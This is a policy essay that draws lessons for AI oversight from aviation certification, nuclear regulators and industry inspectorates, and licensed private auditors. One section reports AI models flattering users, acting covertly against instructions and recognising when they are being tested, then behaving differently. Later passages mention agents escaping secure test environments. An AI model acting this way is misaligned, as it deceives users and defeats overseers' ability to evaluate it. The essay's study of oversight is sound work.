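An airliner's design stays largely fixed after certification. A frontier model can also be kept fixed, because every copy of its weights is identical and the developer can preserve the exact version it tested. But developers often revise their models and connect them to new tools. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and user trials had looked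 good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It had no test for flattery before release. As with MCAS, a change to an approved product had effects that the usual checks did not cover. An AI regulator would need its own rule on changed products, and the reviewers' advice to assess each change as part of the whole aircraft would suit models well.

Aviation's use of failure rates is harder to apply to AI. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a billion requests would produce about 300,000 failures. Aircraft engineers avoid this limit by combining the known failure rates of independent parts, but nobody can break a neural network down into such parts.

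In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to estimate rare failures directly by measuring how likely each test question was to draw out a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The method could help a regulator estimate risks from ordinary use, but it assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones. That assumption doesn't hold when someone is deliberately searching for a weakness.

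AI also has many tests but little agreement on what their results show. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. A regulator could fix this by setting standards for testing, as the FAA does.

It would be harder to fix the problem that AI models, unlike aircraft, can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. In another 2025 experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from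 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior. They could not tell how much of the improvement would last in real use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release for this reason.

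Aviation certification therefore offers AI a better model for organizing oversight than for proving that a product is safe. An AI agency could have its own staff review every new kind of capability, let company employees handle routine checks, and give those employees direct access to its engineers. It should not let a pre-release approval remain valid for years, as a type certificate does. Google hopes that other countries would automatically accept FARO's verdicts, but passengers were safer in March 2019 because China, Europe and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA.

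## Nuclear power: a public regulator and an industry inspectorate

The FAA relies on employees of the companies it regulates, whereas American nuclear plants have two inspectors, one public and one private. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse a reactor a license or shut it down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the utilities and has no legal power over them, but its inspectors examine plants more closely than the NRC's do. Supporters of self-regulation for AI laboratories can cite INPO as a success, but INPO has always had the NRC's legal authority to back it up.

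### Why Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage and regulate the new industry. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how soon the two jobs conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, although the agency had not finished its safety review. The AEC's own committee of reactor experts found too little information to conclude that the plant could run safely, but the AEC still granted the construction permit. A cooling problem later melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

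During the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, which angered the utilities. According to the NRC, critics thought the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak. Both sides came to agree that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law that separated them on October 11, 1974, and the NRC began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025). Promotion went to a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

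In 1979 a presidential commission complained that the NRC still had "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". CAISI has a milder version of the AEC's problem, because it has to evaluate American models and also resist foreign regulation of them that the US government considers burdensome.

### Licenses, inspections and fees

A company that wants to build a reactor can apply for a construction permit and later an operating license, or for a single license that covers both. In March 2026 the NRC added a third route, intended for new kinds of reactor. NRC staff review the design and the company's safety analysis, outside experts advise the agency, and opponents with a stake in the project can ask for a hearing. The NRC must approve a commercial reactor before it runs, while Anthropic's plan would require no such approval for a model.

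Two NRC inspectors work full-time at every operating plant, and specialists visit. Since 2000 the agency has graded problems by their importance to safety and inspected plants with poor results more heavily. Under the earlier system, 41 percent of plant employees in a 1994 survey commissioned by utilities said the NRC had retaliated when a plant refused its requests. In 1997 Congress's auditors made nearly the opposite complaint, that the agency let some badly run plants leave problems uncorrected. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third. Congress thus made the agency change its methods without deciding any individual case itself. The industry praised the new system, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC.

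The NRC collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for work on a particular application or inspection, and licensees also pay an annual fee, roughly $5 million for an operating reactor. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the annual fees make up most of what the hourly charges don't cover, so a slow review brings the NRC little or no extra money. President Trump nonetheless accused it, in a 2025 executive order, of dragging out reviews to "maximize fees". Delays do cost the applicant more, so Congress made the NRC charge developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate, which was $148 in 2025, less than half the usual one. Longstreth and colleagues would go further and fund licensing from general taxation.

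An AI regulator could be funded as the nuclear regulator is, with a budget set by Congress and fees set by rule, so that no laboratory could bargain over its share.

### The inspectorate the utilities built

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier and recovered in time. The reactor's manufacturer knew about the Davis-Besse incident, but a clear warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

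The utilities founded INPO before the end of the year. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, spend a week or two at each plant about every two years, watching people work and comparing what they see with INPO's standards. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and sends the lessons to all its members. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this "self-regulation through peer review" and says the industry gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members.

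INPO rates each plant but does not publish the ratings. At its annual conference, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant comes last has to explain the ranking to the other chief executives, whose opinion probably matters most to him. If a company does not improve, INPO goes to its board. According to a presentation for the think tank CSIS, this pressure can lead to a change of leadership or even a shutdown. The presentation also says that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

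Utilities also face financial pressure. INPO's ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance, and Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get any. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of every large reactor to contribute, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

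INPO's secrecy may help plant employees speak more freely to a visiting engineer, since their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but it also means that neighbors of a badly rated plant never learn its rating. A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government could keep such material secret if the company that supplied it would not normally make it public. AI laboratories that voluntarily share test results with CAISI may be able to rely on similar protection. The public can still learn about nuclear plants from the NRC, which publishes most of its own safety inspection reports, but it has no similar source of information about frontier models.

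### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. A chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert quotes an INPO evaluation from December 1984 that found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO kept pressing the company, but little changed.

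On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators regularly slept on duty. It was the first time the agency had closed a plant over the behavior of its staff. Philadelphia Electric proposed a recovery plan, but INPO thought the company's senior management was the problem. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that its basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and was unlikely to. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and did not let the first reactor restart until April 1989.

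INPO had recognized the decline at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company deal with it. The NRC could close the plant but would have found it harder to tell a private company to replace its executives. Once the reactors were idle and losing money, the directors had a strong reason to listen to INPO. The case therefore supports combining a public regulator with a private one, rather than relying on the private one alone.

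### How much of the improvement was INPO's work

The fullest account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other*, which the political scientist Joseph Rees published in 1994 after more than a hundred interviews. The title refers to the utilities' discovery in 1979 that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees found that safety practices had been appalling before Three Mile Island and credited INPO with much of the change. He thought it worked by building a shared professional morality, so that managers came to judge themselves by INPO's standards as well as the government's rules. He also recognized that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC, because a utility that ignored its peers could expect trouble from the regulator.

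In the 1980s, American nuclear plants produced only about 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at constant full power. By 2000 they had begun to pass 90 percent. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that in 1998 MIT researchers modeled INPO's effects and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

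But other things changed in the same years. After 1979 the NRC expanded its resident inspections and tightened the rules for training operators, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In the 1990s many states deregulated electricity, and larger companies bought up single plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised plants' operating performance by about 10 percent. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Rees's interviews can show that executives felt the pressure, but not how many accidents it prevented.

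The consultancy StoneTurn counted no fatal injuries among about 55,000 nuclear workers from 2003 to 2008, against 20 among about 38,000 hydroelectric workers. Hydroelectric operators had no equivalent of either INPO or the NRC, so the comparison cannot show which of the two made the difference. A low rate of ordinary accidents is also weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown. INPO probably helped, since it found real faults and persuaded companies to fix them, but nobody has measured how much.

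Both the NRC and INPO missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick still held back the cooling water. Shortly before, the plant had received the best possible mark on all 17 of the NRC's performance indicators.

The NRC had suspected a related problem. In 2001 it asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracks by the end of the year, and when the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted more time, NRC staff drafted an order to close it. But the agency agreed to let the reactor run until February, and its inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the company expense. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.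 Good ratings had made the plant look safe to everyone who relied on them. The NRC and the industry inspectorate were also less independent of each other than they appeared, because both depended on the company's account of the plant's condition.

### Collusion before Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

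Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement that Congress had ended in the United States in 1974. The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant. The regulator did not make TEPCO act. In 1993, a government safety commission had decided that operators need not prepare for a long power failure, and then asked the operators to write the justification. The industry also lobbied through its trade association to delay or weaken new rules.

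This is much stronger evidence of capture than exists for CAISI, and it meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than the FAA's record with Boeing does. The public interest was clear, policy moved away from it, and the commission documented the industry's efforts to cause that shift. Japan also had a private body, founded in 2005, that borrowed from INPO's methods but had little influence over utilities whose regulator would not challenge them. After the accident, Japan created a new regulator outside the ministry, and the industry replaced its private body with a stronger one.

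### The NRC since 2024

The United States has recently moved partway back toward a regulator that also promotes nuclear power. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, Congress told the NRC to write a mission statement under which regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. In its new statement, of January 2025, the NRC says it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This alone need not weaken safety, since a regulator that blocks safe reactors for no good reason also does harm.

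Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), goes further. It makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the agency's mission. It also requires a decision on any new reactor within 18 months, cuts staff outside licensing and requires a rewrite of all the agency's regulations. The order criticizes the NRC because only two of the reactors it has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That figure reflects the industry's decline but is a poor measure of how much the agency contributed to it. Longstreth and colleagues point out that reactor orders were already declining before Three Mile Island, and that cheap gas and weak demand undermined the revival of the 2000s.

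The order also lets the White House budget office review and approve reactor safety rules, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, and the president dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenters in *Trump v. Slaughter* listed the NRC among the agencies whose heads a president could now remove without cause. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the country no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, disagrees and argues that rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly, according to Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*.

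Meanwhile the NRC has less capacity to check what companies tell it. At a hearing in May 2026, a commissioner said the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. In March the NRC voted for changes that, with others already under way, will reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that 25 years of data show better performance and that many inspections found very little. Resident inspectors will stay. By 2028 plant owners will run the mock attacks that test their own guards, with the NRC watching, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

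The agency's outside advisers will also review less. A rule of November 17 ends the automatic referral of license renewals to the expert committee that had objected to Fermi 1. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* says the rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections. In October the NRC let applicants for commercial licenses reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had overseen. Critics feared that this would bypass civilian review, but according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, the agency answered that it would still make its own evaluation.

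No accident has followed from these changes, and some may be sensible, but it is a problem that the NRC is making so many at once. In a September letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, count 27 rulemakings. They ask whether anyone has studied the combined effect and what evidence would persuade the NRC to restore a rule it had dropped. Davis-Besse is a reason to take the second question seriously, because the plant's good marks had also seemed to justify confidence.

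Nieh has defended fewer government inspections partly by citing the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO is thus becoming a reason to reduce the public supervision that once gave it force. INPO's membership is also less secure than it was. All the utilities that run nuclear plants still belong, but of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors.

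### OpenAI's comparison with the IAEA

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in "Governance of superintelligence" that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. This body would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power.

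The real IAEA has less power than that. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They measure declared stocks of uranium and plutonium, compare them with each government's records, and install cameras and seals. Countries that have accepted an additional agreement must also admit inspectors to other sites at short notice. But the treaty that requires inspections exempts the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers, which accept only the inspections they choose. The agency cannot force its way into a site or punish a government. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the same five states can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA mostly gives advice on the safety of power plants, and it visits when a government invites it.

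An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could count advanced chips and large data centers, which are about as hard to hide as some nuclear facilities. It could not account for model weights the way the IAEA accounts for uranium, because weights can be copied without anything going missing. It would also need access to the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and the IAEA's experience suggests that the strongest countries are the least likely to grant it.

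### Do INPO's conditions hold for AI?

The utilities accepted INPO because they believed that one accident could destroy the industry. The Fukushima accident later supported that belief by leading Germany to abandon nuclear power and dampening hopes for new American plants. AI companies share some of this fear. The break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed others besides OpenAI, and the White House Accord followed within months. But an AI company can also gain from a rival's trouble. When the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, its competitors could keep selling theirs. Customers can switch chatbots in a minute, and they may blame a failure on one developer rather than the technology.

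Congress could strengthen the common interest by copying Price-Anderson and requiring every frontier developer to help pay for a catastrophe that any one of them caused. Each developer would then want to know how the others trained and secured their models. The law would need to be accompanied by inspections, because sharing the costs might also make each developer a little less careful.

A second condition was that utilities did not compete for customers. In 1979 most had a regional monopoly, and state commissions let them recover reasonable costs through their rates. A utility lost nothing by showing another how to maintain a pump. INPO kept its members after some states introduced competition, so a monopoly is not strictly necessary. But utilities all sell the same product, whereas AI laboratories compete on the quality of their models, and a method that makes a model follow instructions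 more reliably also makes it a better product. Laboratories could share reports of attacks and escaped agents with little harm to their business. They would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers watch a training run for two weeks, and antitrust law is another reason for caution.

Oil companies borrowed INPO's form under different conditions. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the presidential commission on the spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation, as Claims Journal reported at the time. The commission's final report warned against housing it in the American Petroleum Institute because the institute is the industry's main lobbying group, but the companies put their new Center for Offshore Safety there.

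INPO's inspectors also had a clear idea of what good work looked like. Many had trained to the same strict standards in the Navy's nuclear program, and they could compare dozens of reactors of a few basic designs. An inspector of frontier laboratories would have no laboratory to use as an example of good practice on the hardest matters, such as determining whether a model is deceptive.

AI is furthest from meeting the third condition, a strong public regulator. Philadelphia Electric ignored private criticism for more than two years and gave way only after the NRC closed its plant. SAFA would have no such agency to back it up, since CAISI cannot stop a release. The Commerce Department's export controls set no published standard that a private inspector could help companies meet. For a private AI inspectorate to work as INPO has, Congress would first need to give a public agency the power to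 shut down a model and staff who can judge when to use it.

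## Private auditors licensed by government

INPO worked because a public regulator backed it. Governments can also combine public authority with private expertise by licensing firms to audit AI developers. The developer would hire one of these firms, as a public company hires an accountant to audit its books. In 2026 California and Illinois each enacted part of such a system. Both states let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and a large experiment in India found that auditors hired this way routinely reported false results.

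### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark set out the theory behind these laws in "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019) and developed it in "Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance" (2023). Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first paper and later co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments oversee frontier developers.

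In their scheme, the government first sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then propose ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for licenses. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and monitors its customers. The government monitors the regulators, and can suspend or revoke a license if a regulator's customers miss the required outcomes. FINRA, by contrast, has no competitors, and the SEC reviews its individual rules.

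Hadfield and Clark think AI changes too quickly for legislatures and agencies to write good technical rules. A private regulator could raise money from investors, pay market salaries and profit from inventing better tests. If one regulator spent three months reading a developer's documents and another built software that found the same problems in a week, developers would prefer the second and the public would lose nothing. Competition also protects developers, because they could leave a slow or arbitrary private regulator but can't leave a government agency.

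But a company could also leave an auditor for being strict. Suppose an honest report would lose an auditor a client worth $5 million a year, while a lenient one would carry a 1 percent chance of being exposed and losing a license worth $100 million. The lenient report would cost the auditor $1 million on average, compared with $5 million for the honest one. The government would have to raise the chance of exposure above 5 percent to make honesty more profitable. The temptation to be lenient is greater in frontier AI than in most industries, because there are so few developers that one client could provide much of an auditor's income.

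Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licenses of regulators whose customers produce bad outcomes. This should work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare regulators' records. It is much less useful against a catastrophe that has never happened, because every regulator will have the same perfect record until the first failure.

Paying regulators for each violation they find may not help either. In "Both Eyes Open" (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modeled a regulatory market in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most profitable strategies. They found that companies learn to behave well when they face a careful regulator. The regulator then finds no violations, earns no bounties and has no reason to keep improving its methods. They recommend that governments always pay regulators unless they miss a violation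 they should have caught. To do that, the government must be able to discover what the regulator missed, so it still needs capable testers of its own.

### How California's bill changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) covers its many later versions. In March 2025 its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. The state attorney general would designate the certifiers. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have a complete defense in court unless it had engaged in intentional misconduct. This version came closest to Hadfield and Clark's theory, although it offered developers the defense as an incentive instead of requiring them to buy oversight.

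According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the liability shield would protect even a company that noticed serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system and put it on the road anyway. If the car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence. The committee's staff also warned that certifiers might compete for customers by lowering their standards. Each certifier would audit its own independence, and the attorney general could not change the certifier's plan.

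The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify and that it was one of them. Fathom was asking the state to create a market it hoped to enter, which gave legislators good reason to look closely at the qualifications. Its arguments could still be right, and a group that believes in private certification might well want to provide it.

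Trial lawyers and children's advocates objected to the bill's shield, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet complained that industry would have too small a role in the certifiers' work. McNerney agreed to weaken the shield to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. The bill then stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee.

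McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption and gave the attorney general's role to a new state commission. By June the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a stricter one for safety. Approved auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs, would apply the second set. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the philanthropic Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, among the supporters. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to write standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transportation.

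On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and its standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the change in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. The bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, and no senator voted against the final version (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, along with a companion bill, AB 1405.

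### What California's two laws do

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can gain or lose IVO status. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise and independence. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

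The legal protection that certification offers has been reduced to one sentence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance fears that this will push companies into defensive audits, and it wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. Mild pressure to get audited may be the most useful part of the law, since it rewards companies for being careful while still letting people they injure sue. But trial lawyers had told the Senate committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good independent standards, so the provision probably adds little.

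The alliance has a stronger objection when it complains that the law doesn't specify who decides which standards count. It also points out that the law doesn't require applicants to have any minimum experience or independent proof that their methods work. The agency can still add such requirements, and much of the law's value depends on whether it does.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who sells an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the same agency. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its procedures and the standards it applies, but doesn't have to pass an examination. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the audited part of the company during the previous 12 months. An early version of the bill stopped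 auditors from joining the company for a year afterward. The final law forbids them to negotiate for or accept a job there only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could give a company a favorable report and apply for a job there soon after.

Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules, and they have long experience with conflicts of interest. The arrangement does not ensure that they can judge a frontier model, although professional rules require them to be competent for the work they accept.

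Even a register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the agency's estimate for an earlier version, reported in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's entire reported budget.

### Illinois and the proposals in Congress

Unlike California, which approves auditors but does not require developers to hire them, Illinois requires audits and leaves developers to find the auditors. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), SB 315 made Illinois the first state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, and the audits begin in 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both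 supported the bill.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed the safety framework that the law makes it publish. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audit therefore measures the company largely against its own standards. Google's procedural audits have the same weakness, but Illinois makes the company publish a high-level summary of the findings and lets the attorney general and the state's emergency agency see the report. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law, so someone harmed by a developer's broken promise could not sue under it.

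In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combines the two states' approaches. According to the Assembly committee, CAISI would license IVOs, and each large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. CAISI would receive the results, so it could compare IVOs and notice one that never found anything wrong. It could also discipline IVOs.

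| | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 | Great American AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors? | A state agency designates IVOs and registers other auditors. | The law sets standards for auditors, and the developer finds one that meets them. | CAISI licenses IVOs. |
| Who picks and pays? | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer, every year | The developer, twice a year, from the licensed firms |
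| What can auditors see? | The laws give no right of access, but a registered auditor must report important gaps. | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| What follows a bad report? | The company receives it, with suggested remedies where appropriate. | The attorney general can read it and enforce the law. | CAISI can refer the matter to the attorney general or another agency. |

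The Assembly committee mentions no protection from lawsuits for companies that pass an audit under the Illinois law or the federal draft. A weakness of the federal draft is that an administration could use CAISI to license a lenient auditor for a company it liked or to threaten a strict auditor.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on October 7. MeriTalk reports that NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, including agents that escape from secure testing environments. The government and independent experts would test these systems continuously, and auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they needed. This audit is closer to a license than the Illinois audit is, because it would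 take place before release. MeriTalk's report does not mention who would choose the auditors or whether a failed audit would stop the release.

No federal audit requirement has followed. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, writing after the White House Accord, noted that several bipartisan proposals would require audits or allow dangerous systems to be suspended, but that none had become law. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its new session begins in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. The November elections improved the prospects of Cantwell's framework more than those of Obernolte's draft, since Democrats will control both houses and Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee. The president could still veto either one.

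### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting factories choose

The best evidence on who should pick and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, a court order required the state's most polluting factories to submit an audit each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution board.

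The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). Working with the board, they divided 473 factories at random into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the existing system. For two years, the other had a new system with three main changes:

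1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements, so that auditors knew someone might catch a false reading. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

The researchers also had engineers check factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, or fine airborne dust, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had simply written down a figure that would pass.

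Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year also reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer, so the difference came from the incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest amount. Most of the reduction came from the factories that had been furthest above the limit. Those factories also had the most to fear from the board, which could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

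The researchers introduced all three changes in the experiment together, so they could not fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment and repeat measurements. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest of the three might get much less of the benefit.

The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can take a second reading in a factory chimney with a standard instrument and compare it with the first. A second team testing a frontier model would need the same access as the first team, and the two might reasonably disagree about what counts as dangerous. Repeat checks would work better on the routine questions of conduct that would suit a FINRA examiner.

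Although financial auditing has settled standards, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023. It chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. Still, neither the Illinois law nor California's two laws require anyone to repeat a sample of AI audits.

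### Separating payment from selection

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when government relies on private assessments but lets the companies being assessed choose the assessor. American regulators wrote ratings into rules on what banks and funds could hold, so the issuers who paid for the ratings needed good ones. A bank assembling a mortgage security could approach several agencies and hire the one with the most generous opinion. The federal commission that investigated the 2008 crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies already had official recognition when they made their worst mistakes, so licensing alone had not protected investors. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to certain new securities, but the final law made the SEC study the idea first, and the SEC never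 adopted it.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose such a system for AI. They complain that the public depends on tests by developers or by evaluators whom the developers select. This is a slight exaggeration, since CAISI also tests models. Their proposed federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and use the money to support the auditors. It would also assign each audit, so a developer would help to pay for the work without choosing who did it.

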